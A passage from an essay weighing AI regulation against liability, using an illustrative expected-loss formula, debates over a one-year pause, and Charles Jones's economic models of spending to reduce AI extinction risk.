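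Stout also notes that a verifier would have to certify a system again whenever it changed. Ball says developers make small updates to their models almost every week. Frequent checks would be expensive, but if the verifier checked less often, the certificate would apply to an outdated version of the model.

A bad certificate can do harm as well as waste money. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. An Ohio bill could have this effect, because courts would presume that a verified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victims proved otherwise. If the verifier were lax, the presumption would weaken liability without making the model any safer.

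### A formula for the comparison

A fair comparison therefore has to account for rules that backfire. The figures below are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented figure |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance of catastrophe without the rule | 2% |
| q | Chance that officials design and run the rule well | 0.4 |
| e | Share of the risk that a good rule removes | 0.3 |
| b | Share of the risk that a bad rule adds | 0.1 |
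| s | Chance that the rule leads to an equally large catastrophe of the state's making | 0.1% |
| H | Loss from a catastrophe | $100 trillion |
| C | Cost of the rule, including benefits of AI that people lose | left open |

The rule is worth having if

H × (p × [q × e − (1 − q) × b] − s) > C

A loss of $100 trillion is about the value American agencies would put on ten million deaths, at $10 million each. On average, the rule removes 6 per cent of the original risk (0.4 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.1). Since that risk is 2 per cent, the rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.12 percentage points. The danger from the state itself adds back 0.1 points. The net reduction of 0.02 points is worth $20 billion, so the rule is worth adopting if it costs less than that.

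Officials in this example fail more often than they succeed, yet the rule is still worth up to $20 billion, because a good rule removes three times as much risk as a bad one adds. Showing that regulation usually goes wrong therefore doesn't prove that this rule is a mistake. But if q falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the rule loses $60 billion, even if it costs nothing to run. Ignoring C, the rule breaks even when q is 0.375.

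Advocates of regulation sometimes argue that the possible harm is so large that governments have to act. The next table shows what happens when only the size of the harm changes.

| Loss from a catastrophe | Gain before cost if q is 0.4 | Gain before cost if q is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $0.2 billion | –$0.6 billion |
| $100 trillion | $20 billion | –$60 billion |
| $10,000 trillion | $2 trillion | –$6 trillion |

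A larger H makes a rule that lowers the risk more valuable and a rule that raises it more harmful. It can justify a more expensive rule, but only if the rule lowers the risk. The size of the harm therefore isn't enough to choose between market and government, because it multiplies the damage from government failure as well as market failure.

The chance of catastrophe, p, matters mainly in relation to s. Leaving out C, the lowest q at which the rule pays is

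(b + s ÷ p) ÷ (e + b)

With the other figures unchanged, the break-even probability that officials run the rule well is 0.5 if p is 1 per cent and 0.275 if p is 10 per cent. If p is below about 0.33 per cent, the rule creates more danger than it removes, even if officials are certain to run it well.

This helps to explain the dispute under Tabarrok's post between Richard Ngo and people far more pessimistic than he was. Ngo's fear that governments would do worse safety work than companies belongs in b, and his fear of totalitarianism belongs in s. If s is 2 per cent, someone who puts p at 80 per cent should support the rule if q is above about 0.31, while someone who puts p at 10 per cent should support it only if q is above 0.75. They could agree about how competent governments are and how dangerous government powers would be, and still reach opposite conclusions about the rule.

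The formula can also compare liability alone with several other arrangements. The figures for state licensing are the same as before, and those for the other two arrangements are also invented.

| Arrangement | e | b | s | Gain before cost if q is 0.4 | Gain before cost if q is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private verifiers | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.02% | $80 billion | $330 billion |
| State licensing | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1% | $20 billion | $420 billion |
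| State monopoly | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5% | –$380 billion | $520 billion |

The ranking reverses when q rises from 0.4 to 0.9. A more powerful arrangement can both prevent and cause more harm, so the case for it depends more on competence. In practice q would differ between arrangements. Stout's worry about payments amounts to a claim that q is low for private verifiers. With these figures, private verifiers would make things worse if their q were below 0.24.

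### A one-year pause

A rule can lead to deaths as well as financial costs, which is why Barnett argued that a one-year pause would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile. Valuing each life more highly doesn't strengthen the case for a pause, because it increases the harm from delay as much as the benefit of survival.

Kokotajlo's estimate of at least ten points was for a pause right around the arrival of AGI. He guessed that a one-year pause would have about half the benefit of a ten-year pause, though he called the guess "not super stable". Barnett found it plausible that a pause could meet the 0.7-point threshold, but he doubted the explanations he had heard of how it would make AI safer.

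Another commenter, Amalthea, pointed out that the relevant risk is the chance of catastrophe *if* people build AGI. Someone who puts the overall risk at 10 per cent, but sees only a 50 per cent chance that AGI will arrive, is estimating a 20 per cent risk if it does. Since Kokotajlo's pause would begin only when AGI was close, it should be judged using the 20 per cent figure.

In their exchange over the 0.7-point bar, neither man accounted for the possibility that a pause could go wrong. Elsewhere in the discussion, Kokotajlo worried that companies would capture the rules and produce a "selective pause" that exempted the large developers that most needed to pause. His disillusionment about this was part of why he left OpenAI.

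Suppose that a successful pause lowers the risk by ten points and a failed one changes nothing. Even with a 90 per cent chance of failure, the pause would lower the risk by one point on average, which is still above the threshold. If a failed pause instead raised the risk by one point, the average benefit would be only 0.1 points. The chance of success would then have to be above about 15 per cent to meet the threshold, which is still a low requirement. But if a successful pause lowered the risk by only two points, and a failed one still raised it by one, the chance of success would have to be above 57 per cent. Kokotajlo's argument therefore depends heavily on his estimate of ten points.

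### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones models what a reduction in the risk from AI would be worth. He starts from the $10 million at which American agencies typically value a life, which makes avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death worth $100,000 to the average person. That is more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000. For comparison, he estimates that Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of a year's output in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent.

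In his main case, there is a 1 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending the equivalent of one year's national output would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. For the United States, this would be roughly $4.6 trillion a year. The calculation counts only people alive today. Giving some weight to future generations raises the best level of spending to 29.5 per cent of output.

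Jones then ran ten million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the risk, the value of life and how well the spending works. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1 per cent of output a year. But in a third of the simulations it was zero, usually because the risk was small and the spending did little to reduce it.

Jones assumes a level of effectiveness and leaves open which policies would achieve it. His model has no equivalent of b or s, so spending never makes matters worse. In the first invented example, a rule that works removes 30 per cent of the risk, but the average reduction after allowing for failure is 6 per cent, one fifth as much. If Jones's spending programme were also one fifth as effective as he assumes, the best amount to spend would fall from 15.8 per cent of output to nothing. His model is good evidence that a working remedy would be worth a great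 deal, but a government would have to estimate how often such programmes fail before using the model to justify a particular one.

An earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), considers the benefits that people lose if they do without AI. Jones imagines an AI that raises economic growth from 2 per cent a year to 10 per cent but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. The acceptable risk depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer. If each doubling of income brings the same improvement, however rich people already are, a risk of up to 35 per cent is acceptable. If the benefit of income has a ceiling, as economists often assume, the limit falls to 4.9 per cent in his middle case. Even infinite income would raise that limit only to 7.1 per cent.

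The limit rises to 29 per cent in the middle case if AI also halves the death rate. Longer lives don't lose their value the way extra income does, and a lower death rate offsets the added risk of death. The loss from delaying AI therefore depends heavily on whether AI would cure diseases, as it does in Barnett's test.

Jones's basic choice is between using the AI and doing without it, while most regulation tries to make AI safer and keep its benefits. He mentions that it may be best to wait until researchers can't lower the risk any further. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a post that builds on his model, calculates how long a pause should last. An error in its original code could cause it to miss the best length. In the corrected version, from August 2025, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

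### When the probabilities are guesses

Critics can fairly object that all these probabilities are guesses. Jones says that the risks in the simplest model of his 2023 paper are "completely made up", and small changes in them greatly change the result. If using AI carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year, and extra income keeps its value in the way just described, the best choice in that model is to use AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance that humanity dies out. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the best choice is to stop at once.

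The result of the invented example is just as sensitive to its inputs. The $20 billion gain disappears if the chance of a state-made catastrophe is 0.12 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, and nobody can estimate the chance of a future dictatorship that precisely. Suppose someone will commit only to ranges: p between 1 and 10 per cent, q between 0.2 and 0.6, e between 0.1 and 0.5, b between zero and 0.2, and s between zero and 0.5 per cent. The result could then be anywhere from a loss of $1.9 trillion to a gain of $3 trillion.

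That range is too wide to determine which policy to choose. In practice, the decision will depend on who has the burden of proof, and the formula gives no reason to place it on either side. The rule fails under Peirce's presumption in favour of liberty, but it may pass if developers must show that their models are safe.

But people who refuse to write down numbers still rely on guesses. A legislator who accepts the other figures in the first example and votes against the rule is acting as if q were below 0.375, or as if the rule's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. Writing the figures down lets people see whether they disagree about the danger of AI, the competence of officials or the risk of tyranny. Two people who disagree only about competence could then study how similar agencies have performed, instead of arguing about extinction.

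Multiplying separate estimates can also mislead when the quantities depend on each other. Jones observes that AI is most likely to threaten humanity when it could also make people far richer, because both require it to be very capable. A rule that slows AI would therefore tend to forgo the most wealth when the danger is greatest. Officials' competence may also change with the danger, since a frightening incident could make governments more attentive or make them panic.

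### What expected loss leaves out

Some people will reject the calculation even if they accept the numbers, because it adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them or whether those people consented. A project that earned its developer $200 billion and imposed an expected loss of $100 billion on strangers would count as a net gain.

Libertarians usually raise rights as an objection to regulation, since a licence requirement stops people from doing research and selling what they make, but the strangers put at risk have rights too. Ball, who opposes most AI regulation, writes that even societies built on classical liberalism have "a legitimate interest" in limiting catastrophic misuse of new technologies, and he cites John Stuart Mill, Friedrich Hayek and Robert Nozick. On this view, the state may be entitled to stop a developer from endangering people without their consent, regardless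 of the total gains and losses.

Rights can also exclude certain ways of enforcing a rule. One proposal would build monitoring into AI chips to detect dangerous uses. Ball objects that this would create a security weakness in every chip and might let the government watch all computing on them. Someone who regards such surveillance as a violation of privacy would rule it out before doing any calculation. If doing without the monitoring lowered e from 0.3 to 0.25 in the first example, the $20 billion gain would become a $20 billion loss. But officials who can't watch everyone's computers are also less able to build a dictatorship. If s fell from 0.1 per cent to 0.05 per cent as a result, the rule would produce a $30 billion gain instead. Protecting the right could then reduce expected loss as well.

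Jones also acknowledges that his models treat a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each person faces the same chance of dying. Many people feel that extinction is worse, since nobody would be left to carry on. Making H larger allows for this, but it only multiplies the result without changing its direction.

People who argue from rights also need probabilities. Every driver has a small chance of killing a stranger, and hardly anyone thinks that driving violates the stranger's rights. So anyone who says that AI developers have no right to endanger the public must say how much danger is too much and estimate whether a particular model exceeds it.
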